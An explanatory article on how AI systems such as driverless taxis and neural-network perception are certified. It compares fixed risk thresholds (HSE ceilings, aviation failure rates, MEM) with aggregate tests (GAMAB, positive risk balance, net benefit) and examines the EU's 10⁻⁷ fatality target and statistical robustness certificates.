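# Fixed Safety Thresholds and Aggregate Outcome Tests in the Certification of AI Systems

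## What safety certification decides and two ways to set the bar

Safety certification is a formal decision that a system meets the conditions for use, made by a regulator, an independent body or the system's maker. Aircraft, lifts and medicines have long needed it. AI systems are now candidates too, including driving software, software that looks for disease in scans, and general-purpose models released to the public. The certifier has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and there are two broad ways to do this, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same system. A fixed threshold is a limit or rule, set in advance, that each system must meet regardless of benefits elsewhere. An aggregate outcome test sums harms, and sometimes benefits, over everyone affected and compares the total with that of an alternative, such as human driving.

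### What a certificate permits and who grants it

A certificate covers only a stated use. An automated driving system is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. These conditions are called the operational design domain, and they include the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the designers intend the system to work. A certificate for dry motorways does not justify using the car in a snowbound city. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose AI models need a similar boundary, because they have so many possible applications that nobody can otherwise assess their risk.

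Who grants the certificate depends on the country and the product. Under type approval, the usual European arrangement for cars, an authority approves a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator steps in later if a defect turns up. In a third-party audit, an independent body inspects the design, the test results and the maker's procedures. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes two routes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in Britain, proposed for automated vehicles. A maker could obtain type approval under international standards, or show "at least an equivalent level of safety".

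The manufacturer sometimes sets the bar instead of the body that grants the certificate. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving leaves the manufacturer to define the acceptance criterion, the stated condition under which a system's remaining risk counts as acceptable. The paper adds that ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, prescribes measures for each class of hazard without giving the level of risk those measures should achieve. That was good enough for driver-assistance features, because a human driver could overrule them and so served as the reference. A system that does all the driving has no such reference, so someone has to state the criterion explicitly.

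Zero risk cannot be that criterion. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists adversaries, rare situations, behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and dangers nobody has thought of as obstacles to it in real-world systems. Testing does not remove these obstacles. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) notes that testers cannot test for situations they are unaware of, and that nobody can prove statistically that automated cars are safer than human drivers until the cars are on the market. Banning all risk would also mean losing benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of electricity, which carries a yearly risk of death of around one in a million for each person but saves many more lives than it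 takes.

Rule-makers therefore accept some risk. The European regulation and the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) quotes a United Nations framework under which a vehicle must not cause "any non-tolerable risk". Such phrases have no definite meaning until someone sets a criterion for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the maker has applied all safety measures.

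### Three choices behind the contrast

Fixed thresholds and aggregate outcome tests differ in three ways, and in practice a regulator decides each one separately: what to measure, whether to set a number or name a comparator, and whether benefits may offset harms.

A regulator can measure how a system behaves. Khlaaf gives the example of a requirement that a driverless car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can also measure how often components fail, using figures such as the mean time between failures. These figures suit hardware, which breaks at random and at known rates. Khlaaf argues that they suit AI badly, because software fails for reasons built into its design, and a system can do harm while doing exactly what its makers specified.

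Regulators can also look past the machine to the people around it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces to the engineer Chauncey Starr a distinction between individual risk, now usually the yearly probability that a single person dies, and societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths. Total expected harm is a further quantity. For an automated driving system, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes an estimate that amounts to

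R = Σ (crash probability × consequence × exposure),

where exposure is how often a traffic scenario arises and the sum runs over every scenario in the operational design domain. The formula has no term for who gets hurt. It also gives one crash that kills ten people the same weight as ten crashes that kill one each, whereas HSE holds that society minds the single disaster more and that safety decisions should reflect this.

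A numerical safety threshold can itself be based on a comparator, meaning the person, system or practice against which certifiers measure the AI system. According to a legal text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, the Union based its first common safety targets for railways on the existing performance of national railways, so that safety would not fall anywhere. Once set, a number stays the same until someone revises it, even if the comparator's performance changes. If a car must instead match human drivers directly, the test gets harder as those drivers get safer.

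A fixed threshold can also apply to an aggregate quantity, not just to a single person or a single part. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years. HSE derived this figure from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns against applying the figure to very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

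The last choice, about offsetting, determines whether a threshold is fixed in the sense used here, meaning that no benefit elsewhere can justify an exception. HSE criticises both pure positions. A strict limit on everyone's risk tends to make regulators assume unrealistic worst cases, overestimate danger and impose costs out of proportion to the gain. Weighing costs and benefits alone sets no upper limit on risk, so in principle it could allow any level of danger to somebody if the gains were large enough. An offset can count lives saved in one group against lives lost in another, or count money and convenience against lives lost. People who object to one kind may accept the other.

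### The established acceptance criteria

The plainest criterion is a ceiling on individual risk. If rᵢ is person i's yearly probability of death from the activity and L is the limit, the rule is

rᵢ ≤ L for every person i.

HSE puts L at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It treats a risk above L as unacceptable whatever the benefits, because it holds that every individual has a right to some level of protection. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE calls these figures guidelines, leaves room for exceptional cases, and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in agriculture, forestry and inland fishing was 1 worker in 12,984, far below the limit for workers, and the rates in construction and mining were lower still.

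Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which German transport engineers use, ties the ceiling to the safest years of life. Death rates reach their lowest point at about the age of ten, and a new technical system must not add significantly even to that minimum, Rₘ. Since people live among many technical systems at once, the railway standard EN 50126 allows any one of them a twentieth of it:

rᵢ ≤ Rₘ / 20.

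*Risk Assessment*, course material by Haugen and Rausand, uses old mortality figures that put Rₘ at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, which makes the limit 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Using newer figures, Junietz and colleagues arrive at a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 400,000. The limit fell by three quarters because child mortality had fallen, a change unrelated to the machines.

French rail and metro engineers use a comparator instead. Under GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), a new system must carry no more risk overall than an equivalent existing one:

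R(new) ≤ R(existing).

The word "globally" matters because the rule, as Haugen and Rausand explain, does not concern particular risks. The new system may therefore distribute danger quite differently from the old one. The rule also requires an existing system for comparison, and many AI functions have no mechanical predecessor because until recently only people could do the job.

Positive risk balance fills that gap by taking the human as comparator. It is the condition that an automated system causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces:

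H(automated) < H(human).

A German ethics commission made the phrase prominent in 2017. Koopman and Widen consider the condition necessary but not sufficient, partly because a lower total can hide a shift of risk from one group to another (a risk transfer).

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a rule about effort, and it applies to each possible safety measure in turn. It goes back to a 1949 English case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith put the risk on one side of a scale and the sacrifice in money, time or trouble on the other. The owner could leave the measure out only if there was "a gross disproportion between them". As a formula, a maker may omit a measure only if

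sacrifice / benefit of the risk reduction

is far above 1. How far depends on the danger, because HSE reads the case law as justifying a larger ratio where the risk is greater. Haugen and Rausand attribute to HSE a factor of 10 near the upper limit, but HSE's own guidance states that it has formulated no algorithm for the factor and that duty-holders must argue the case on its circumstances. The same guidance excludes the maker's ability to pay. A struggling start-up and a rich competitor face the same test.

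Expected net benefit drops the tilt towards safety. For a measure that only protects people, Haugen and Rausand's simplified version is

N × (ΔR × V − O) − I > 0,

where N is the number of years in service, ΔR the yearly reduction in expected deaths, V the value of preventing one death, O the yearly running cost and I the initial investment. V stands for what a company or the public would pay for that much less risk, and common values lie between 1 and 15 million US dollars. To judge a whole system, an analyst adds its other benefits, such as cheaper travel. Medical regulators weigh benefits against harms too, through benefit-risk assessment, a structured judgement that need not put everything into money.

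Regulators seldom use one of these rules alone. HSE's framework sets a ceiling on individual risk and applies ALARP below it, and each rule covers a weakness of the other. A ceiling gives a maker who has already met it no reason to improve. With ALARP alone, a regulator can certify a system that is as safe as anyone can reasonably make it but still not safe enough, as might be true of a program that misreads one stop sign in 200.

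In 2021 a group of German safety engineers proposed applying this pairing to AI components. The maker's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) would contain a numerical claim and an ALARP claim. Their example is a mobile factory robot that must recognise when a person signals it to go first. The numerical claim is that the robot falsely detects such a signal in at most one of N cases. This claim is supported by test data that the developers did not use to build the system, and it comes with a confidence level. For example, the chance of wrongly confirming that the target is met might have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The ALARP claim rests on the developers' work during design, training, analysis and operation, where they keep improving the system until further effort brings no reasonable gain.

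The claim that demands more work determines what the maker spends. N can come from MEM or from a positive risk balance, so a fixed target can be based on an aggregate comparison. The positive risk balance may be easier to meet. The engineers concede that the ALARP claim is open to attack because nobody yet knows well which safety measures work best for AI, and that the numerical claim has little field evidence behind it.

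### One service under every criterion

Suppose a company wants to replace a region's human-driven taxis with driverless ones. Passengers and pedestrians bear the risk, and the invented figures below count only deaths that the taxis cause.

| Group | People | Yearly risk of death, human drivers | Yearly risk of death, driverless | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 200,000 | 4 in 100,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 | 8 before, 1 after |
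| Pedestrians | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 before, 3 after |
| Both | 300,000 | | | 9 before, 4 after |

The service is within HSE's limit of 10 in 100,000 for the public, since the people most at risk face 3 in 100,000. It also satisfies GAMAB, with the human-driven taxis as the existing system, and shows a positive risk balance, with four deaths instead of nine. The risk to pedestrians has tripled, but neither comparison takes this into account.

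Under MEM, by contrast, the driverless service fails. Its risk to pedestrians is three times the older limit of 1 in 100,000. Its risk to passengers is within that limit but above the newer one of 1 in 400,000. The human-driven taxis also exceed the limit, by a factor of four for passengers. A regulator who refuses the driverless service on this ground but lets the human-driven taxis continue keeps a service that kills five more people a year.

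Junietz and colleagues avoid some of this by setting a separate limit for each group. They would allow users of automated cars on German motorways a yearly risk of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, because users choose the technology and benefit from it, but would cap the new risk to any passer-by at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, about a thirty-fourth as much. If a regulator applied those figures here, the passengers' risk would be within their limit, but the pedestrians' risk would be 120 times theirs.

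Now suppose that preventing a death is worth $6 million, and that cheaper and quicker journeys are worth $40 million a year after the service's costs. Saving five lives a year adds $30 million, so the expected net benefit is $70 million a year and the service easily passes the net benefit test. Suppose also that a better night-time sensor would prevent one pedestrian death a year at a cost of $9 million a year. Under the net benefit test, the company should leave the sensor out, because it would reduce the net benefit to $67 million. Under ALARP, the company has to fit the sensor, because its cost is 1.5 times its benefit, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate. The service as first designed therefore fails under ALARP.

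ALARP gives the pedestrians only limited protection. When a safety measure moves the same hazard from one group to another, HSE weighs the added risk to one against the benefit to the other. Its example is a fan that draws fumes away from workers and blows them towards the public. By that reasoning, the benefit to passengers could outweigh the added risk to pedestrians. Only a limit on the risk to each person would rule this out, and HSE's limit is too high to do so here.

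Under the German engineers' combined criteria, the service passes with the sensor if the target comes from the positive risk balance. If the target comes from MEM, the service still fails, because the sensor only lowers the pedestrians' risk to 2 in 100,000.

The aggregate tests can give different results for a less safe design. If the driverless taxis killed 15 people a year, six more than the human drivers, the service would fail GAMAB and the positive risk balance. It would still pass on expected net benefit, because the six extra deaths would count as a loss of 36 million dollars and the better journeys as a gain of 40 million.

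## Aircraft failure rates and a statistical certificate for neural networks

A regulator who wants a fixed threshold for AI can take one from aviation. For decades, rules for large aircraft have limited how often each kind of failure may happen. The strictest limit, for failures that would kill several people, is about once in a billion flight hours. Two researchers now propose using the same figure for neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI. Whether it suits them depends on where the figure came from and on the other safety measures used in aviation.

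### A maximum rate for each severity

The American rule is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains how to comply with it. The manufacturer works out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong. Each outcome is a failure condition, and its severity determines how often it may occur on average. European guidance uses matching severity classes and probabilities.

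| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
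| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA treats these figures as orders of magnitude, so a calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still pass in the last row. It requires no calculation for minor failures. The table makes no allowance for benefits, so an autopilot that prevented ten crashes a year would still have to keep its own catastrophic failures within the limit. The limit is therefore a fixed threshold in the strict sense, but it applies to failures of the machine, whereas the ceilings that HSE and the German transport engineers use apply to each person's yearly risk.

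### Where one in a billion comes from

The number began as a share of all accidents. In the 1960s the British aviation authority was writing a safety standard for Concorde, and it put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Later it assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred failure conditions that could prove catastrophic. An appendix to the FAA guidance recounts this history, which comes down to two lines of arithmetic:

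10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 1/10 due to aircraft systems = 10⁻⁷

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ for each condition

The authority used only the first line for Concorde, as a cap on all catastrophic system failures combined. To prove that an aircraft met the cap, manufacturers had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which turned out to be too laborious. Giving each failure condition an equal share of the cap meant they no longer had to do the addition. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the values since.

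This fixed threshold is therefore an aggregate target divided by 100, the assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions. If that assumption is wrong, the individual limits no longer add up to the target. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit on every one and still have three times the intended total risk. The FAA states that the values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It keeps them because aircraft designed using them, along with several other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. The threshold is thus still justified by aggregate outcomes, as it was in the 1960s, when it was derived from the overall accident rate.

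### Why testing cannot confirm the number

A simple calculation shows how much flying it would take to confirm a rate of one in a billion. Suppose a failure strikes at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−λn), which shrinks as λ grows. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

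e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing might still fail as often as 3 times in 10,000 hours, which is 300,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. Testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to bring the bound down to a billionth per hour, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. If one failure occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If the design changed significantly, the earlier hours might no longer count.

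The aggregate figures behind the threshold are much easier to check because regulators can observe them in service, unlike the individual limits derived from those figures. Confirming a severe accident rate of one per million hours takes 3 million hours without a severe accident, which a thousand airliners accumulate in a year if each flies 3,000 hours.

Manufacturers get around this by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. In one of the FAA's examples, two failures together would be catastrophic, and one of them can go unnoticed for a while, such as a fault in a backup that isn't in use. If the chance that the hidden fault is present is 1 in 1,000, and the other part fails once in a million hours, the combination occurs about once in a billion hours. Manufacturers can estimate both inputs from testing and service records, but the result holds only if the two failures are independent.

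Much of the rest of the aviation rulebook protects that independence. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however rare the failure is. Engineers must look for events that could disable the main part and its backup together, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a leak, and for design or maintenance errors common to both. The FAA does not insist on a probability where a meaningful one can't be obtained. It considers mistakes by pilots and mechanics infeasible to quantify. For some evacuation equipment, it accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds.

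Design errors need yet another approach, because a programming error is present in every copy of the software from the start and has no rate of wear to measure. Testers can try every state of a simple device, but a complex system may have states that nobody can fully list, or too many to try. For such systems the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process in which the manufacturer writes down all the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the finished design meets them. The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous the process has to be. DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to keep this work traceable throughout. Most of the evidence for critical software therefore describes how people made it, and very little is a measured failure rate.

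### Learned components and the rules still in draft

Developers build a neural network by collecting examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers fit the examples, rather than by working from requirements down to lines of code. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes that requirements handed down from the aircraft to its parts may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that this behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. An auditor who reads the weights will learn little about what the network does in fog. Redundancy also helps less, because two copies of the same network fail on the same picture, and two networks trained on the same photographs may share a weakness. Engineers therefore cannot safely multiply the two failure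 rates to estimate how often both networks will fail together.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) summarises the agency's guidance, under which the applicant has to define the operational design domain, show that the data represent it, and show that the checks cover all of it. One suggested method divides the range of conditions into small boxes and checks each for enough data and stable behaviour. The number of boxes quickly becomes unmanageable, since ten conditions, such as altitude, light and visibility, with ten bands each make ten billion boxes.

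None of this is binding law yet. EASA sorts AI into three levels: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. Its guidance from March 2024 covers the first two levels. In November 2025 it published its first proposed rules, which set general standards for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency's responses were still pending. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular fields of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance for Level 3 and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments until 12 August.

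The industry standard for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that contains machine learning is late. A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International has worked on it since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983, and opened a draft for comment in August 2025. Slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with the supporting papers to follow in June 2027.

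Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and as forbidding safety-related systems to continue learning in operation. A cap on criticality would presumably keep neural networks out of functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, so no network would have to meet the limit of one in a billion on its own. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035.

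This caution could leave a collision-avoidance network unapproved for years even if it would prevent more crashes than it caused. EASA accepts in its paper that some AI applications demonstrably reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Under an aggregate outcome test, a regulator could weigh that gain against the new failures a network introduces. EASA asks for more evidence where the danger is greater, but it also holds that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, and it describes no way for an applicant to offset a weaker case in one area with a benefit in another.

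### A certificate in two stages

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, are unsuitable for safety-critical functions. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to certify such systems. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require risk to be acceptable without defining acceptable risk as a number or giving a method for measuring it. The EU does have a fatality target for driverless vehicles, so their further claim that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates is too strong, but their objection is fair for most other uses of AI.

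They take aviation as their model and cite a 2011 paper for the claim that no failure of software certified under DO-178 has caused a commercial crash. That paper predates the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the flight-control software did what its designers had specified but relied on a single faulty sensor. One can still say that the software did not fail, but this offers little reassurance. The crashes support Khlaaf's point that a system can do harm while meeting its specification.

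In the first stage of the proposal, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the perturbation domain, ε, which is the range of disturbances, such as sensor noise or different phrasing, within which the system's answers must stay stable. Levy and Perl insist that δ is a value judgement that engineers cannot derive from the system. They compare it to a speed limit, through which society tacitly accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The authority must publish δ before anyone runs a test, so that a developer cannot choose the threshold after seeing the results.

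In the second stage the developer tests the system with two statistical tools that Levy and colleagues built earlier. The first, RoMA, examines one input at a time, for example a photograph in which the network has correctly recognised a pedestrian:

1. It creates many random variations of the photograph within ε.
2. It runs each variation through the network and notes the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
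3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it rescales them with a standard mathematical transformation and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely a random variation is to push a wrong label past a set level of confidence, which counts as a failure.

The second tool, gRoMA, extends this to a whole category, such as all pictures of pedestrians. It draws n pictures at random, applies RoMA to those that the network classified correctly, and averages the results into an estimated failure probability, p. It then adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far an average over a random sample can stray from the true average. In its one-sided form, the upper bound is

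p + √( ln(1/α) / 2n ),

where α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The system passes if the bound does not exceed δ.

Neither tool needs access to the network's weights, so an outside body can test a commercial product whose maker keeps them secret. Anyone can repeat the test against the same δ and ε and may find that the certificate was wrong, a check that process documents do not allow. After an update, the developer repeats the test. Exact mathematical proof, the main alternative, requires full access to the network and becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

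RoMA's estimates are accurate by ordinary standards, but not accurate enough to be useful at the level aviation demands. On 300-neuron networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they differed by less than 1% from the exact probabilities, which can be calculated for networks this small. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, RoMA estimated 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a probability of one in a billion.

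### The emergency brake example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, taken straight from aviation, and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise as the sensor ages. If δᵢ is the failure probability allowed under disturbance i, and ωᵢ measures how often the disturbance occurs, the condition is

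Σ ωᵢ × δᵢ ≤ δ.

Levy and Perl give a weight only for noise, which is 1 because noise is always present. If, for illustration, glare occurred in a tenth of operating hours and scratches in a hundredth, the regulator could set limits of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for glare, 2 × 10⁻⁸ for scratches and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for noise, for a weighted sum of exactly 10⁻⁹. A developer who did better on glare could ask for a looser limit on scratches. The scheme therefore allows trade-offs between risks, as an aggregate test does, but under a fixed cap. The British authority similarly divided the Concorde total among failure conditions, but gave each the same share.

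The example stops there. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept, and it contains no trained network, no test pictures and no measured failure rate. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer work out the sample size in advance for δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, but they do not work it out. With the formula above it takes one line. Even if RoMA estimated no failures at all, so that p = 0, the margin would fall to a billionth only when

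n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures.

At a million pictures a second, the test would last about 73,000 years. Simply counting failures, as the rule of three does, would take 4.6 billion pictures at the same confidence, half a billion times fewer. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative" and might force developers to abandon safe systems. At the threshold they chose, every system would fail, because nobody could finish the test. The method suits modest thresholds, such as a failure probability of 1 in 100, which would take about 23,000 pictures, but the case study applies it to one of the most extreme thresholds in engineering.

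RoMA needs far fewer variations per picture only because it assumes the shape of the curve. For a probability of one in a billion, the failure level must be about six standard deviations from the average score, but a thousand random variations will rarely produce a score more than four standard deviations away. The estimate therefore depends on a part of the tail that contains no data, which the check for normality cannot examine. Levy and Perl also warn that the test will certify an unsafe system if the sampling misses a small region of inputs where the network fails badly.

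The certificate also differs from an hourly failure rate in two ways. As Levy and Perl describe it, gRoMA works only on pictures that the network already classifies correctly. If the network overlooks one pedestrian in fifty in perfect visibility, the calculation excludes those cases. The result bounds how likely a disturbance is to make a correct classification wrong, which is narrower than what the paper calls the system's "true failure rate". The units also differ, because the target is a rate per hour and the test yields a probability per disturbed picture. The paper gives no way to convert one to the other, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour.

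The threshold borrowed from aviation is also doubtful. The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from taking a tenth of an accident rate and dividing it by a hundred, and none of those three numbers applies to cars. An emergency brake also usually backs up a human driver. One that missed a pedestrian in every thousand emergencies would fall far short of the aviation figure but could still prevent most of the collisions that drivers now cause. Levy and Perl would answer that the authority sets δ and may choose a different value. That is true, but choosing a value requires weighing lives saved against lives lost.

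### Whether a single decision may go ahead

Even a sound certificate of this kind describes a system's behaviour over many inputs. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that this leaves open whether the system should carry out a particular decision, and proposes a "Right-to-Act" check before each one. The check consists of required conditions C₁ to Cₙ, each of which a decision a either meets (1) or fails (0):

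allow a only if Cᵢ(a) = 1 for every i.

The conditions might require enough evidence, proper authority, or a way to reverse the action. If any condition fails, the system waits, asks for more information, or passes the matter to a person instead of acting. Lavi offers the check as an addition to Levy and Perl's certificate.

In Lavi's example, a platform's AI proposes to disable a user's account. Automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, past suspicion and the model's high confidence push the score above the threshold, so an ordinary scoring system would disable the account. But nobody has verified the context, and the signals might come from a hacked device or coordinated false reports. Under Right-to-Act, the missing verification blocks the decision regardless of the score. A statistical certificate would not have helped this user, because a system can wrongly disable one account in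 10,000 and still stay within its certified error rate.

Lavi also claims to prove that a scoring system cannot do what Right-to-Act does. The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold without the missing one, which depends on where the threshold is set. If four yes-or-no conditions count one point each and the threshold is four points, the scoring system and Right-to-Act agree in every case. Lavi allows for this by treating such a system as hard constraints written as a score, but this reduces the theorem to little more than the claim that trade-offs are possible wherever the rule permits them.

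The practical difficulties are greater. A system deciding whether to close an account can safely refuse to act, because the account can stay open for another day, but an emergency brake that refuses to act half a second before a collision could be fatal. Lavi also leaves the content of the conditions to each field. Aviation already has such a condition, since a manufacturer normally cannot justify a design with a catastrophic single point of failure by showing that the failure is rare. Engineers can look for such a point in the drawings before the aircraft flies, whereas a program or a person would have to judge whether an AI system has "sufficient context" for every decision. Both make mistakes, and a regulator who wanted to know how often would again have to estimate a failure rate.

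## The European Union's fatality target for driverless vehicles

In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission suggests that a manufacturer of driverless vehicles could treat one death per ten million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, as an acceptable risk. The figure is based on road deaths. Aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition is a hundred times stricter, but it applies to equipment failures rather than deaths in crashes. The regulation also contains a long list of driving requirements, so a manufacturer has to satisfy fixed thresholds as well as an aggregate outcome test.

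### Driving requirements and the risk they leave

The regulation covers the type approval of automated driving systems for three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, as robotaxis and shuttles do; driving a fixed route between two hubs; and automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. Annex II lists what every system must be able to do, such as obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in, detect the limits of its operational design domain, and stop safely after a serious failure.

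Annex III sets numerical requirements for some of these duties. In town and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must not hit a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist doing so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person from view, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The European Transport Safety Council commented on the draft that pedestrians and cyclists often move faster than this, but the Commission kept both speeds.

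When another vehicle cuts in, the duty to avoid a crash depends on how much time is left. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision exceeds

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the closing speed, β the strongest braking that the rule assumes, ρ the time the system takes to start braking, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds, which gives 1.64 seconds at a closing speed of 60 km/h. For a shuttle with standing passengers the answer is 3.63 seconds, because the rule assumes braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared, presumably so that nobody falls over. A shuttle therefore has no absolute duty to avoid a car that cuts in three seconds ahead, but an ordinary car does. If a pedestrian or cyclist gets in the way, the rule assumes the full 6 metres per second squared even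 with people standing. The Commission weighed the passengers' safety against other people's when it wrote the threshold, and an official who applies the threshold does not weigh them again.

A manufacturer may depart from these numbers if it documents its own safety metrics, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and later supports this with data from the road. It can therefore replace the limit for a particular scenario with a strong enough argument about overall risk.

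Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain that a system may be unsafe in unusual conditions that no explicit requirement covers, or in which it fails to meet a requirement. Point 7.1.1 of Annex II of the regulation addresses this residual risk by requiring the manufacturer to define an acceptance criterion. Where data are available, the criterion must take into account existing accidents, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology.

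The regulation also defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk to the vehicle's occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. As under the French GAMAB rule, matching the existing total is enough, and a lower risk to passengers can offset a higher risk to pedestrians. A separate clause forbids the system to rank lives outside the vehicle below lives inside it, but that clause governs behaviour when a collision threatens and does not limit the number of pedestrian deaths.

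### The legal force of the figure

The number appears only in a footnote to point 7.1.1, which gives "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation" for bringing systems to market. The footnote allows other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can show an absence of unreasonable risk. Ciuffo and colleagues call the figure "merely one example", and their guidance is voluntary too. The binding requirement is that the manufacturer define a criterion, justify it, and show that the vehicle is no more dangerous than comparable services.

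A vehicle with a higher rate could therefore gain approval based on another metric. Meeting the figure does not guarantee approval either. If people parking their own cars cause fewer than one death in ten million hours, a parking system that exactly met the figure would be more dangerous than the drivers it replaced. Levy and Perl's complaint about missing numbers is partly right even here, because the EU has published a number but does not require anyone to meet it.

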